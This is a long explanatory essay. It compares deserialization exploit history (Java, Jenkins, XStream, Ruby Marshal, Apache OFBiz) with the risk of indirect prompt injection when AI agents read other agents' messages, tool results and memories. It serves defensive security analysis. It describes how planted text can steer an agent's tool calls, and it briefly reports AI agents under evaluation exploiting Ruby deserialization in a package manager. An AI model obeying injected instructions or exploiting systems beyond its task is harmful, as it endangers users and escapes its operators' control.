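# What the history of deserialization exploits predicts about AI agents that read other agents' outputs

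## How reading data can run code, and what agents read from one another

Serialization means writing a program's object out as data, to store it in a file or send it across a network. Deserialization means rebuilding the object from that data, and the code that does this is called the loader. A game deserializes data when it restores a saved position, and so does a warehouse's software when it reads an order sent by a web shop.

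With many common loaders, the incoming data determine which kinds of object the program builds, and building some kinds runs code. A stranger who can supply the data can therefore influence what the program does. In *An In-depth Study of Java Deserialization Remote-Code Execution Exploits and Vulnerabilities*, Sayar, Bartel and colleagues counted 364 numbered entries, called CVEs, for this weakness in the public register of software vulnerabilities over about ten years, as of June 2021.

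AI agents are language models that call tools in a loop and read the results. Like programs that deserialize data, they read material that somebody else wrote and then act, and more and more of that material comes from other agents. Whether the history of deserialization exploits is a useful guide to AI agents depends on how closely the two mechanisms match.

### Loading an order record

Suppose the shop's website sends the warehouse program this record, in a simplified notation:

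```
type:      shop.Order
number:    1042
item:      teapot
quantity:  2
note:      leave with the neighbour
```

The last four lines are plain values. The first is a type marker, a field inside the data that names the kind of object to build. In languages such as Java the definition of a kind of object is a class: it sets out which fields the objects have and which methods, or pieces of code, work on them. OpenJDK, the project that develops the open-source version of Java, specifies the order in which Java's own loader works. Applied to the teapot order, and leaving out special cases, it runs as follows:

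1. The loader reads the type marker, `shop.Order`.
2. It looks for a class of that name among the classes available to the running program, and stops with an error if it finds none.
3. It creates an empty object of that class.
4. It fills in the fields. If the class defines its own set-up code for this job, the loader runs that code.
5. It hands the finished object to the program that asked for it.

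Set-up code in a class has legitimate uses, such as recalculating an order's total. In Java, this code is a special method. For most classes that allow serialization, the loader skips the constructor, which is the code that normally runs when a program creates an object. If the order contains a customer object, the loader rebuilds the customer the same way before it returns the order.

If the warehouse program checks that the loaded object is an order, the check comes too late, because the class's code runs in step four and the program has nothing to inspect until step five. Had the marker named some other class, the loader would have found that class, built an object from it and run its set-up code before the program noticed anything wrong. Sayar and colleagues show this with a Java program that expects a string but converts the object to one only after loading has finished. The *Deserialization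 Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for developers, gives the same warning about Microsoft's .NET platform.

A useful check has to run after the loader reads the marker and before it builds the object. *SER12-J. Prevent deserialization of untrusted data*, a coding rule from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, recommends checking at this point with an allowlist, which rejects every class except those the programmer has named. (A blocklist accepts everything except named items.) The rule calls choosing the classes "a real challenge", since hostile data can make a program hang even through a standard collection class.

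The other remedy is to take the choice of class away from the data. Microsoft removed a loader named BinaryFormatter from .NET in 2024, saying that any loader whose input carries information about which objects to create is "a security problem waiting to happen". Microsoft considered the design itself at fault, so fixing the code would not have been enough. It added that text formats that work this way are no safer than binary ones. A data-only format can express values such as numbers and strings but cannot name code or classes to load. Plain JSON, the text format much software uses to exchange records, is data-only. Some libraries add type markers to it, however. OWASP rates one such library, json-io for Java, as unsafe without special configuration because a field in the JSON can name any class.

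### The flaw and the gadgets

The damage a hostile record can do in step four depends on which classes the loader can find. A gadget is ordinary code, already in the program, that an attacker can trigger by choosing what the loader rebuilds. For Java, Sayar and colleagues define it as a method that uses objects or fields an attacker can control. A gadget chain is a sequence of gadgets, each calling the next, that together produce a harmful effect. The attacker chooses only the objects and the values in their fields, and sends no new code.

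The loader only needs to be able to find these classes; the program itself may never use them. A large program typically carries many libraries that its developers included for unrelated purposes. The Java exploits that Frohoff and Lawrence demonstrated in 2015 used code from such libraries.

The flaw is the loading of untrusted data. Gadgets make the flaw useful to an attacker but are, in the words of Sayar and colleagues, "ultimately not flaws on their own". Often the flaw is in an application and the gadgets are in libraries that other people maintain. CMU SEI notes that whether an attacker can exploit the flaw depends on the classes present where the program runs. An auditor therefore can't determine this from the program's own code alone, and the answer can change over time. Sayar and colleagues found that a library's developers could introduce a gadget merely by making a class public,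 that is, open to use by other code. MITRE's *CWE-502*, the entry for this weakness in a widely used catalogue, advises developers to remove unnecessary gadgets and to add only acceptable classes to an allowlist, but warns that people keep discovering new gadgets and that the measure is not sufficient alone.

### What an agent takes in

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the cycle for agents that developers build on its Claude models. The model receives the user's prompt, standing instructions from the developer, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. A model's context is all the text it reads before producing its next output. The model responds with text, requests to call tools, or both. The surrounding program runs the requested tools and adds the results to the context, and the model reads everything again and decides what to do next. The loop ends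 when the model responds without requesting a tool. In Anthropic's example, a user asks the agent to fix failing software tests. The agent runs the tests and finds three failures, reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports success.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the same loop as a formula. At step $t$ the agent chooses its action $a_t$ by

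$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t)$$

Here $f$ is the language model and $p$ is the user's prompt. $Tr_{t-1}$ is the trajectory, the list of all earlier actions, each paired with the resulting observation. $M_t$ is memory, which persists across tasks or sessions. The sign $\sim$ means that the model draws the action from a probability distribution, so the same inputs can lead to different actions. The paper's running example is a cooking assistant that looks for a healthy recipe and orders the ingredients. The recipes it finds become part of the trajectory, and its memory holds the user's dietary restrictions.

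Another agent may have written any of the inputs to the right of the bar. These inputs reach the reading agent as messages, tool results or memories.

Messages are the clearest case. In a common arrangement, one agent starts a subagent, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes as a separate agent with a fresh context that solves a single problem and reports the answer to its parent. Willison also quotes Anthropic's account of a research system built this way, in which a lead agent gives each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task. Even the subagent's $p$ is therefore a message from another agent.

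Tool results include web pages, files, database records and the output of commands. They can also include messages from other agents. An agent built with Anthropic's kit starts a subagent by calling a tool, so the subagent's report comes back as a tool result, just as a list of files would.

Memories are whatever an agent or its program saves for later. The lead agent in Anthropic's research system saves its plan because the system cuts off contexts longer than 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). A memory that seems to be the agent's own can contain text copied days earlier from someone else's page or message. Ordinary software has had the same problem with saved files. Microsoft notes in its security guide to BinaryFormatter that a program reading back its own saved state seems safe until users swap save files or someone breaks into the cloud storage that syncs them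 between machines.

OWASP's (2025) list of the ten main risks for agent applications has separate entries for these routes, one for poisoned memory and context and one for insecure communication between agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the second entry as covering unauthenticated messages, which an attacker can forge.

### The program that parses and the model that reads

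Input from another agent can do harm at two layers. The first is the conventional software around the model, which parses incoming data and turns the model's output into tool calls. At either step, it can use a value without checking it as it should. Microsoft (2026) reported two serious flaws of this sort in Semantic Kernel, its framework for building agents, and has since fixed both. Either could have let injected text run unauthorised code on the machine hosting the agent. Microsoft concluded that the model had behaved as designed by turning language into tool calls, and that the fault lay in how the framework and tools trusted the result. The deserialization flaws in LangChain, another such framework, also belong to this layer.

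The other layer is the model, which even a flawless parser cannot protect. If the teapot order is written in a data-only format with no type marker, the parser handles "leave with the neighbour" as an ordinary string, but a model that reads the record reads it as an instruction.

Models have no reliable way to separate instructions from data. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts ordinary programs, which have isolated interfaces for different inputs, with agents, which keep everything in a single context. Markers in the text show where the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool results begin, but according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), those markers are the only separation, and the model processes all the text through the same mechanism. *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), from Austria's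 computer emergency response team, CERT.at, describes a similar mistake by a person. A chief executive forwarded a fraudulent email to a secretary with the words "please handle this", meaning that the secretary should judge whether it was genuine, but the secretary did what the email asked.

Prompt injection is text that someone places in material a model reads and that the model follows as an instruction. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, which the attacker types to the model, from indirect injection, which the attacker leaves in a web page, document or tool output that the agent fetches. Reading data from other agents mostly creates a risk of indirect injection.

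The definition needs refining because an agent should sometimes follow instructions it finds in data. A delivery agent, for example, should act on the customer's note about the neighbour. Siu and colleagues object to defining every embedded prompt as an attack. They propose that an indirect attack must meet two conditions. The instruction comes from a source without authority to give it, and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. By this standard, the same request to delete a file can be routine tidying in one setting and sabotage in another, so an agent can't tell which it is from the wording alone.

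OWASP's 2026 list of risks for applications built on language models also has separate entries for the two layers. SC Media reports that these are prompt injection, which is still ranked first, and improper handling of the model's output.

### The comparison as a hypothesis

The program layer needs little analogy, because a loader inside an agent framework works like any other loader. The open question is whether the analogy holds for the model. The table pairs the parts of a deserialization attack with their possible counterparts in an agent.

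| Deserialization | Agent | What the pairing supposes |
|---|---|---|
| Loader | Model | Both turn what they read into action |
| Type marker | Instruction-like text | Something inside the data selects the action |
| Gadget | Permitted tool call | Legitimate code carries out the harm |
| Class allowlist | Tool allowlist | A limit set in advance contains the damage |

If the pairs match in the ways that matter, defences that failed for loaders should tend to fail for agents, and defences that worked should have counterparts that work for agents. Security writers have compared prompt injection with older attacks for some time. In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier (2024) grouped it with attacks in which a computer treats data as commands, such as SQL injection, where text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command.

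David C raises a serious objection to this reasoning in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, which calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. A database that receives commands and values separately will never execute a value. A language model has no such division to enforce, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C prefers to treat the model as a "confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can manipulate into misusing its privileges. The argument is about SQL, not loaders, but it is relevant to the upper half of the table. A type marker sits in a known place and names one class, whereas CERT.at points out that almost any English sentence can be an instruction to a model, so there may be no equivalent field to check or remove.

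Gadgets and tool calls look more alike. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents that keep their state between requests, describes how injected text can influence which tools an agent calls, in what order and with what values. A hostile record does something similar with gadgets. Siu and colleagues note that individually safe actions can combine into a violation, much as gadgets form a chain. Gadgets are usually present by accident, whereas developers generally choose an agent's tools. However, one of the Semantic Kernel flaws arose because developers had mistakenly offered the model a function that could write files on the host machine, and the main fix was to withdraw it.

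The term "allowlist" can mislead when applied to tools. In Anthropic's kit, the `allowed_tools` setting only approves the listed tools in advance. Other tools remain available subject to permission, and a separate setting blocks tools outright. Even a strict list of tools doesn't by itself restrict the values passed in a permitted call, though Anthropic's kit lets developers write narrower rules, such as one that permits only a particular family of commands. Class allowlists have a similar gap. OWASP warns that a permitted class may have a property that accepts any type of object.

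## Java and Ruby: blocking dangerous classes one by one

For years, when researchers showed that attackers could use a particular Java or Ruby class, maintainers usually blocked or changed that class, and attackers kept finding others. Developers can just as easily write a list of forbidden inputs for an AI agent, so the comparison with agents depends partly on why the lists of forbidden classes failed.

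### Commons Collections

Christian Schneider's *Deserialization Vulnerabilities* traces research on overloading Java programs through deserialization to 2006, and research on running code in them this way to about 2010. In 2015, Chris Frohoff and Gabriel Lawrence presented "Marshalling Pickles" at a security conference. Their work added a set of ready-made gadget chains and a tool called ysoserial that generates the hostile data, so an attacker could use a chain without having to discover one.

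Some of the chains used Apache Commons Collections, a library that adds to Java's own classes for handling groups of objects. Its class `InvokerTransformer`, meant as a convenience for programmers, transforms an object by calling a method on it. An attacker who controls the fields of the rebuilt objects can use it in a chain that runs operating-system commands.

Stephen Breen of Foxglove Security built on the tool, inspected several Java products and described attacks on each. The products included the application servers WebSphere, JBoss and WebLogic and the build server Jenkins. Eckenfels and Gregory report in *Apache Commons statement to widespread Java object de-serialisation vulnerability* that some programs loaded objects before checking who had sent them.

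Sayar and colleagues recount that in 2016 an attacker took control of 2,000 computers at San Francisco's transport agency through a Java deserialization flaw in a web server. Their search of the public register returned 104 entries for Java, 79 of them from 2015 to 2020, with a spike in 2016 that they tentatively link to ysoserial. The count is only a rough measure of the danger, because a new tool sends more people looking for flaws and a single gadget can lead to separate entries for several products.

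In Apache's response, Eckenfels and Gregory wrote that the library's classes could not be blamed for the vulnerability, and that fixing the known cases would not make it safe to load untrusted data. They added that people still wanted the known cases fixed, "even when this will only start a Whack-a-Mole game". Frohoff and Lawrence had apparently taken a similar view. They had not thought it necessary to alert the Commons team, so the team started late.

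The team decided to stop the loader from rebuilding `InvokerTransformer`. It also warned users that installing the hardened library "will not make your application resist this vulnerability", because the application would still load untrusted data and other gadgets remained. Chains that used the Groovy runtime and the Spring framework were already public, and Eckenfels and Gregory were quite certain that attackers could combine more classes. They said the best protection was to stop using complex serialization with untrusted parties. An allowlist could limit the damage, but developers might be unable to add one if a framework or application server did the loading.

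Sayar and colleagues traced one of the Commons Collections exploits and found that the eventual patch, version 3.2.2 of the library, changed a single gadget in the chain. That stopped the exploit but left three other gadgets from the chain untouched, and attackers could still use them in new chains.

### Where gadgets come from and how long they last

Sayar and colleagues studied how gadgets enter and leave libraries, using 19 public exploits from ysoserial that let an attacker run code remotely. One exploit needed only Java, and the others relied on a total of 14 libraries. They downloaded every available version of each library, 1,410 files in total, and collected 147 versions of the Java runtime, the software that executes Java programs.

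Each test had the same steps. The researchers generated the hostile file for one exploit, started a small program that loads whatever file it receives, made one version of the library available to it, and recorded whether the attack succeeded. They repeated this for every library version on every runtime. Where an exploit needed several libraries, they varied one at a time and held the others at versions known to work. An exploit that uses libraries with $n_1, n_2, \ldots, n_k$ versions therefore required

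$$147 \times (n_1 + n_2 + \cdots + n_k)$$

runs. One exploit draws on three libraries with 33, 13 and 10 versions, which gives 147 × 56 = 8,232 runs. The total for all 19 exploits was 256,515.

In their tests, the researchers found many more vulnerable versions than ysoserial's documentation listed. For one component of the web framework Vaadin, the documentation named one version, and the researchers found 135 others containing the gadgets. A developer who checked only for the documented version could easily have concluded that a neighbouring release was safe.

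Developers introduced the gadget in eight of the 14 libraries by adding a new class, in three by marking an existing class as serializable, and in two by adding a method. In the last, the scripting library BeanShell, they made a class public. An attack failed against BeanShell 2.0b2, where the class was still private, and worked against 2.0b4, the next version tested. A reviewer who was not thinking about deserialization would see nothing dangerous in such a change.

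Removing the gadgets took between several months and almost 12 years, with an average of almost six years. Commons Collections was widely used, yet it contained its gadgets from 2004 to 2015. Six of the 14 libraries (43%) had no patch. The paper gives the unpatched share as 37.5%, which corresponds to six of the 16 outcomes in its tally of patches.

These figures cover only libraries that already had a published exploit, so they can't be extended to Java libraries in general. Long delays also don't prove neglect. Sayar and colleagues do not argue that library developers should have acted faster, since the flaw usually lies in the application. Some removals were also accidental. Clojure's developers, for example, dropped the relevant package for unrelated reasons. But an application that loads untrusted data is exposed to the gadgets for years, whatever the reason for the delay.

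The same researchers also looked at what application developers did about the flaw itself. They were able to analyse the remedies for 58 register entries:

| Remedy | Entries |
|---|---|
| Switch off serialization or deserialization | 11 |
| Add an allowlist | 11 |
| Add a blocklist | 10 |
| Add checks to the classes | 8 |
| Upgrade a library | 7 |
| Restrict access to network ports | 4 |
| Disable a protocol | 3 |
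| Nothing, because the product had reached the end of its life | 3 |
| Change the configuration | 1 |

Blocklists were thus about as common as allowlists. Upgrading a library was a weaker fix. Atlassian upgraded a library to fix one deserialization flaw in Bamboo, its build server, but a second flaw followed, and Atlassian then added both an allowlist and a blocklist.

### Jenkins and the object inside the object

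Jenkins is a server program that builds and tests software automatically. Its central machine, the controller, exchanges serialized Java objects with the machines that run the builds. For several years its developers maintained a blocklist, which *JEP-200* (Glick, 2018) describes as based on "known or suspected exploits". When a report arrived, typically about an obscure class in Java or in a library such as Groovy, the security team would add the class or its whole package to the list.

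On 2 February, Nemec (2017), in *Bug 1418724 (CVE-2017-2608)*, recorded a Jenkins flaw that let attackers run code by sending XML that named types from Java's image-handling package. The developers extended the blocklist and let administrators customise it in case the new entries broke something.

Less than three months later, Jenkins (2017) announced a way around the list, CVE-2017-1000353, that required no login. The attacker sent a `SignedObject`, a standard Java wrapper that holds another serialized object and a digital signature. The wrapper was not on the blocklist, and Jenkins opened its contents with a new loader that did not apply the blocklist. A longer list would therefore have helped only if it included `SignedObject`.

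The technique was not entirely new. Schneider and Alvaro Muñoz had presented gadgets that cause nested, unprotected loading at a conference in 2016.

Jenkins added `SignedObject` to the blocklist. More usefully, it also deprecated the command-line protocol that had carried the object and made a new one the default. Many servers evidently stayed exposed. In his slides *JEP-200 Update*, Oleg Nenashev (2018) connects the flaw to a large cryptocurrency-mining operation. The US government added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in October 2025, more than eight years after the fix, according to *CVE-2017-1000353 (GCVE-0-2017-1000353)*, a record kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre.

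In January 2018, Jenkins replaced its blocklist with an allowlist. The blocklist had "proven unmaintainable", according to the project's *Plugins affected by fix for JEP 200*, and Nenashev (2018) called it "unsustainable" in *Security hardening*.

The switch to an allowlist disrupted many plugins, the add-ons that supply much of what Jenkins does, because they had been saving and sending objects that nobody had thought to list. Some stored classes from other companies' libraries, and others wrote caches or logging objects to disk by mistake. By the spring the developers had received 119 reports of problems and counted 82 affected plugins, 16 of them still without a fix, according to a status update on the project's mailing list, *[JEP-200]*. Most of the unfixed plugins had fewer than 100 installations. An allowlist causes such problems immediately and publicly, whereas a blocklist rarely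 breaks anything until an attacker gets past it. This difference helps explain why Jenkins had kept its blocklist for so long.

The new rule also made an exception for any class defined in Jenkins itself or in a plugin. Tenable's *CVE-2026-53435* (2026) describes a June 2026 flaw that let attackers make Jenkins load arbitrary types from that group and then impersonate any user.

### XStream and the default list

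XStream is a library that writes Java objects as XML, with type markers, and rebuilds them. Schneider points out that XStream, unlike Java's own loader, can rebuild objects of classes not marked as serializable, which gives attackers more classes to work with.

XStream's maintainers dealt with a code-execution flaw in 2013 and later included a default blocklist. They also offered an optional allowlist, but Schneider found that many developers did not know they needed to configure it. A 2020 flaw, which XStream's *CVE-2020-26217* describes as a variation of the 2013 one, used a different set of classes, none of them on the default blocklist. All of these classes came with Java, so an application could be vulnerable without including any unusual library.

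Someone had reported the same problem three years earlier in a plugin that connected XStream to the Struts web framework, but nobody told the XStream project. The people who maintain a blocklist can only add what they hear about.

Users who wanted to keep a blocklist could add two classes to the default list if they had version 1.4.13. With versions 1.4.7 to 1.4.12, they had to write a list from scratch with at least five types. With anything older, they had to write their own component to reject the dangerous types. Users who had already set up an allowlist as recommended did not need to do anything.

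XStream's developers abandoned the default blocklist in version 1.4.18, in 2021. According to a notice carried by the security company Tenable, such a list "cannot be secured for general purpose". Unlike Jenkins's developers, who knew which program they were protecting, XStream's developers were supplying a list for every application that might use the library, without knowing which other libraries those applications contained or which classes they needed.

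### Ruby's Marshal

Ruby's built-in loader is a module called Marshal. Trail of Bits' *Marshal madness* traces a line of exploits from a bug report that Hailey Somerville filed on 31 January 2013 about the dangers of loading data with Marshal. Ruby's maintainers mostly responded by changing the code that attackers used as gadgets. They were removing dangerous items one at a time from an otherwise open system, although they did not keep a blocklist in the strict sense.

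The next public step came three years later, in 2016, when a researcher known as joernchen published an attack on versions 3 and 4 of Rails, the most common framework for building websites in Ruby. The attack was already obsolete against Rails 4.1 with its default settings.

In November 2018 Luke Jahnke published a far more general chain. Jahnke had written a program to search Ruby's standard library and other common libraries for gadgets, and the resulting chain was "universal", meaning that it did not depend on a particular application. Other researchers soon built on this work. Trail of Bits matches their publications with the releases that closed each hole:

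| Date | Publication | Patched in |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | ooooooo_q reports a Marshal flaw in Rails 5.2 | Rails 5.2.2.1 |
| March 2019 | Etienne Stalmans adapts Jahnke's work to YAML, a text format | Ruby 2.7.2 and Rails 6.1 |
| January 2021 | William Bowling publishes a universal chain for Ruby 2.x and 3.x | Ruby 3.1.0 |
| April 2022 | Bowling publishes an updated chain that works despite the latest patches | Ruby 3.2.0 |

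Each patch blocked the chain it was meant for, but researchers could still use the knowledge behind that chain to build new ones. Bowling's second chain drew on both Jahnke's chain and Bowling's own earlier one.

After Ruby 3.2.0, the problem seemed to be receding, and YAML loading had become safe by default. In March 2024, Alex Leahu of Include Security used a simple text search to assemble a new chain from Rails libraries, though the chain did not work outside Rails. Three months later, Peter Stöckli of GitHub's security team published exploits for four data formats, along with queries that helped developers find unsafe loading in their own code using CodeQL, a tool that follows data through a program.

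Two more researchers, one of them Jahnke, published chains for Ruby 3.4 in October and November 2024, before its final release. A release candidate published on 12 December still contained a bug that made exploitation possible, in code that nobody had touched for 16 years. The maintainers merged a patch shortly before Christmas, and the final version shipped without the vulnerable code. Trail of Bits also found Marshal problems when it audited RubyGems.org, the site that distributes Ruby packages. It rated them minor because they were hard to exploit, but one allowed the same kind of chain.

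After those patches, Jahnke concluded in *Ruby Marshal Kick-off Gadgets* (August 2026) that ordinary features of Ruby also give attackers entry points, and that maintainers are unlikely to remove those features because nobody created them for deserialization.

### Why blocklists fail

A blocklist does not have to contain every gadget. Since a chain breaks when one of its links is missing, the list needs only one class from each chain. Let $L$ be the set of classes the loader can find and $B$ the blocklist. The program is safe if

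$$C \cap B \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every harmful chain } C \subseteq L$$

where $C$ is the set of classes that a chain requires the loader to rebuild. The condition covers chains that nobody has published or even discovered, and an attacker needs only one exception.

Sayar and colleagues use the same rule for constructing a blocklist, which is to include at least one class from each known attack. This is easy for 19 public exploits. But they note that the full list of gadgets in Java libraries is unknown, so no developer can verify that a blocklist covers the rest, even if it stops every exploit in ysoserial.

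The set $L$ also keeps changing. It grows when a developer adds a library, which may bring in others. An update can also turn a harmless class into a gadget, as happened with BeanShell. A blocklist can therefore become inadequate even if nobody edits it or the application's own code.

Even a complete blocklist would have a practical limit, because it must not reject anything that the program legitimately loads. Sayar and colleagues found that all ten real applications they examined declared very general types, such as a list that may hold any kind of object. Judged by the code alone, almost any class might be legitimate, so the blocklist would have to be empty and an allowlist would have to contain everything. The researchers saw two possible solutions, asking developers who know the application well or finding better methods of automated analysis, but expected difficulties with both.

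The condition also assumes that every loader checks the list. In Jenkins the second loader did not, so an attacker could put an object of a forbidden class inside a `SignedObject` and have it loaded even though the class was already on the list. The fault was in where the check took place, so an allowlist can have it too.

Searching for gadgets has become easier. Jahnke used basic program analysis in 2018. By then, researchers also had Gadget Inspector, which examines the libraries available to a Java program and assembles possible chains automatically. Trail of Bits describes the Ruby work of 2024 as professional and almost industrial compared with earlier work. Defenders can use the same tools, but attackers can still use any chain the defenders miss. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents under evaluation had exploited Ruby deserialization in a third-party package manager.

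Java's class system explains how gadgets arise, but the central weakness of blocking classes one by one is common to any list of forbidden inputs. Such a list has to cover every harmful input, so it works well only where someone can identify them all, and nobody could do that for loaders.

### What blocklists can still do

An imperfect blocklist may still be worth having. Many attackers use whatever is already public, and one new entry can disable an exploit that anyone could previously run with a downloaded tool. Eckenfels and Gregory didn't think hardening Commons Collections would cure the problem, but they agreed to it with this in mind, since the published chains were the ones "readily available to attackers today".

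Jenkins provides some evidence that an old blocklist can reduce the damage when a newer defence fails. In August 2026, Jenkins announced that its loader skipped the allowlist when it found a class by a fallback route (Jenkins, 2026). A hostile build machine could exploit this to run code on the controller. The blocklist from before 2018 was still in force, so attackers could load only classes that were not on it and that came with Jenkins or Java. The blocklist narrowed the attacker's choice but did not make the remaining classes safe, and Jenkins rated the flaw critical.

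Ruby's patches also appear to have made exploits harder to build. Leahu's chain needed Rails, which the earlier universal chains did not. Jahnke, who has repeatedly broken Ruby's defences, accepts that hardening makes universal chains harder to build and that the remaining entry points may be harder to use. Jahnke has no reason to flatter the defenders, so this is good evidence about the effort involved. Neither it nor a count of published exploits shows how many attackers gave up.

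The argument that lists give developers time is stronger for allowlists than for blocklists. Schneider recommends a strict allowlist while developers move to another way of exchanging data, because the move can require large changes to a program. Schneider calls checking class names "at least an option" but warns that attackers can often bypass a blocklist with an unknown gadget or through nested loading.

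The value of the extra time depends on what developers do with it. Jenkins replaced its blocklist nine months after the `SignedObject` bypass. XStream dropped its default blocklist about eight years after its 2013 flaw. Marshal was still part of Ruby in August 2026, more than 13 years after Somerville's report. Trail of Bits has proposed retiring Marshal's unsafe behaviour in stages. Ruby would first add a safe loading method that accepts only simple values unless the developer permits more, then warn programmers who use the old one, then make the safe behaviour the default, and finally remove the unsafe version. This would give the owners of existing programs time to convert them, but those programs would stay exposed to new chains until they were converted.

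## Apache OFBiz: an allowlist repaired three times

The developers of Apache OFBiz, open-source software for running a business, wrote an allowlist in 2019 and then had to repair it three times. To write an allowlist, developers need to know which classes their own program has to load. That sounds easier to find out than what a blocklist requires, because a blocklist fails when an attacker knows of a dangerous class that the developers missed.

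### Checking the class before building the object

In *Combating Java Deserialization Vulnerabilities with Look-Ahead Object Input Streams (LAOIS)*, Seacord (2017) credits the idea of look-ahead checking to a January 2013 paper by Pierre Ernst. The idea relies on Java's serialized data containing the name of every class the loader will need, and loading fails if a name is wrong. An attacker can choose the names but can't hide them, so a program can compare each name with a list before it builds the object.

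At first, developers had to write such a check themselves or install an add-on. Java gained its own version through OpenJDK's *JEP 290* (2016), a proposal that became part of Java 9. According to Oracle's *Filter Incoming Serialization Data*, updates in January 2017 brought the same filter to Java 6, 7 and 8. With a filter in place, loading the teapot order works like this:

1. The loader reads the type marker, `shop.Order`, and finds the class.
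2. It passes the class to the filter, along with figures such as how deeply the objects are nested and how much data it has read so far.
3. The filter returns "allowed", "rejected" or "undecided".
4. If the result is "rejected", the loader stops with an error. Otherwise it creates the object and starts to fill in the fields.
5. It goes through the same steps for each object inside the order, such as the customer.

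The filter checks each class only when the loader reaches it, so the loader may already have created the order by the time the filter rejects the customer.

Developers can write the filter as a list of patterns. Java tries them from left to right and applies the first one that matches. A pattern can accept or reject a single class, a package (a named group of classes), or a package and everything beneath it. If no pattern matches, the result is "undecided", which doesn't stop the loader, so a filter that names only the permitted classes also lets in all the others. To make it an allowlist, the developer has to end the list with a pattern that rejects everything else. Seacord shows that the same pattern at the start of the list would reject every class.

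A developer can also set one filter for the whole program. Seacord notes that this filter also covers nested loading, which attackers used against Jenkins, because it applies to the second loader too. Limits on size and nesting are meant instead for attacks in which hostile data exhaust the program's memory, but Seacord found that they stop only some of these attacks.

OpenJDK's proposal deliberately omits any policy on which classes to allow, so each developer has to supply the list that Java checks against.

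In the notation used earlier for blocklists, let $A$ be the set of classes that the check actually lets through. The program is safe if

$$C \not\subseteq A \quad \text{for every harmful chain } C$$

This condition is much easier to maintain than the one for a blocklist. If researchers discover a new chain, or a developer adds a library with gadgets, the program stays safe as long as $A$ does not grow to include a whole chain. But $A$ can be larger than the developers intended, as it was in OFBiz, where the list was too broad and the code that applied it accepted names it should have rejected.

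### OFBiz from 2019 to 2021

According to the Apache OFBiz wiki, the developers responded to the 2015 Commons Collections deserialization exploits by disabling the software's use of RMI, Java's system for calling code on another machine, and offering users an optional allowlist tool. The later flaws were in a different part of the program.

| Flaw | Made public | Error | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
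| CVE-2019-0189 | September 2019 | No check | An allowlist |
| CVE-2021-26295 | March 2021 | Allowlist too broad | A blocklist on top of the allowlist |
| CVE-2021-29200 | April 2021 | Patched with a blocklist, which was too small | A wider blocklist |
| CVE-2021-30128 | April 2021 | Allowlist wrongly enforced | A corrected comparison, and two entry points switched off |

The first flaw was a loader that accepted any class. CERT.dk's *CVE-2019-0189 (GCVE-0-2019-0189)* links to the project's announcement, whose title refers to attackers running code and deleting files. The developers responded with an allowlist in release 16.11.06. They enforced it with their own check, rather than Java's filter, at the point where the loader looks up a class.

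*Automatic Policy Synthesis and Enforcement for Protecting Untrusted Deserialization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues) reproduces the allowlist. Some entries named a single class, but others were broad patterns, including one that matched all of OFBiz's own classes and one that matched every class whose name begins with "java.", which covers much of Java's standard library. The list did block the Commons Collections chain.

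The coding rule from SEI mentions exploits that used core Java classes, though a developer might reasonably assume that those classes are safe. The "java." pattern also admitted the classes for RMI, which the developers had switched off elsewhere. CIRCL's *CVE-2021-26295 (GCVE-0-2021-26295)* (2021) records the resulting flaw, which let an attacker take over OFBiz without logging in.

The developers kept the "java." pattern and added a blocklist with one entry, `java.rmi.server`, rather than replacing the pattern with the particular Java classes that OFBiz loads. The OFBiz developer Jacques Le Roux, quoted by SecurityWeek, said that the change "adds an example based on RMI which is known to be a problem". Within the "java." classes, OFBiz was again blocking only known dangers, and the blocklist failed in about five weeks. Zhang and colleagues explain that attackers could use an RMI class from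 outside the blocked package. The developers then widened the entry to `java.rmi`.

Ridge Security's *Apache OFBiz three Deserialization Vulnerabilities Analysis* (2021) gives a different cause for this third flaw. When the check found a forbidden class, it returned an empty result instead of raising an error, so the program kept running. The repair, recorded in Apache OFBiz's *Improved*, changed both the allowlist entry and the response to a forbidden class. The flaw therefore probably came partly from an overly broad entry and partly from the failure to enforce the list.

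The last flaw was only in how the allowlist was enforced. The check looked for a permitted pattern anywhere in the class name instead of comparing the whole name. A warehouse program with the same mistake that permitted `shop.Order` would also accept `workshop.OrderTool`. According to Zhang and colleagues, the faulty comparison dated from the 2019 allowlist, so the list had been weaker than it looked for a year and a half.

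Ridge Security reports that researchers who checked the repair for the third flaw noticed the loose comparison but let the repair through because they couldn't find a class whose name could be used to exploit it. A researcher at Alibaba soon confirmed that the danger was real.

In the final repair, the developers corrected the allowlist and let users configure the blocklist, as Le Roux (2021) records in *Improved*. They also switched off two components that accepted requests from other programs. As a result, a feature for synchronising databases no longer works unless the user turns one of those components back on, according to Apache OFBiz's *Documented*. Zhang and colleagues consider the policy appropriate after these repairs. However, any later lack of attacks would be weak evidence that the allowlist works, because the developers had also closed the routes by which hostile data arrived.

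OSV's *CVE-2026-31378* (2026) describes a later flaw that let attackers bypass a different OFBiz allowlist, the one for permitted web addresses. The flaw didn't involve loading objects, but it could also let an attacker run code.

### Missing and loose lists

Most Java projects that deserialize data have no list at all. Zhang and colleagues found more than 3,600 such projects among those with at least 100 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, and only about 340 had any policy on what to load. Some of the others may load only data they can trust, so they are not necessarily all vulnerable. But developers can be wrong about which data to trust. In one case the researchers cite, attackers inserted a hostile object through a database that the developers had assumed was safe. New cases keep appearing in widely used software, such as the critical flaw in Apache Camel that OffSeq's *CVE-2026-78162*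 (2026) describes.

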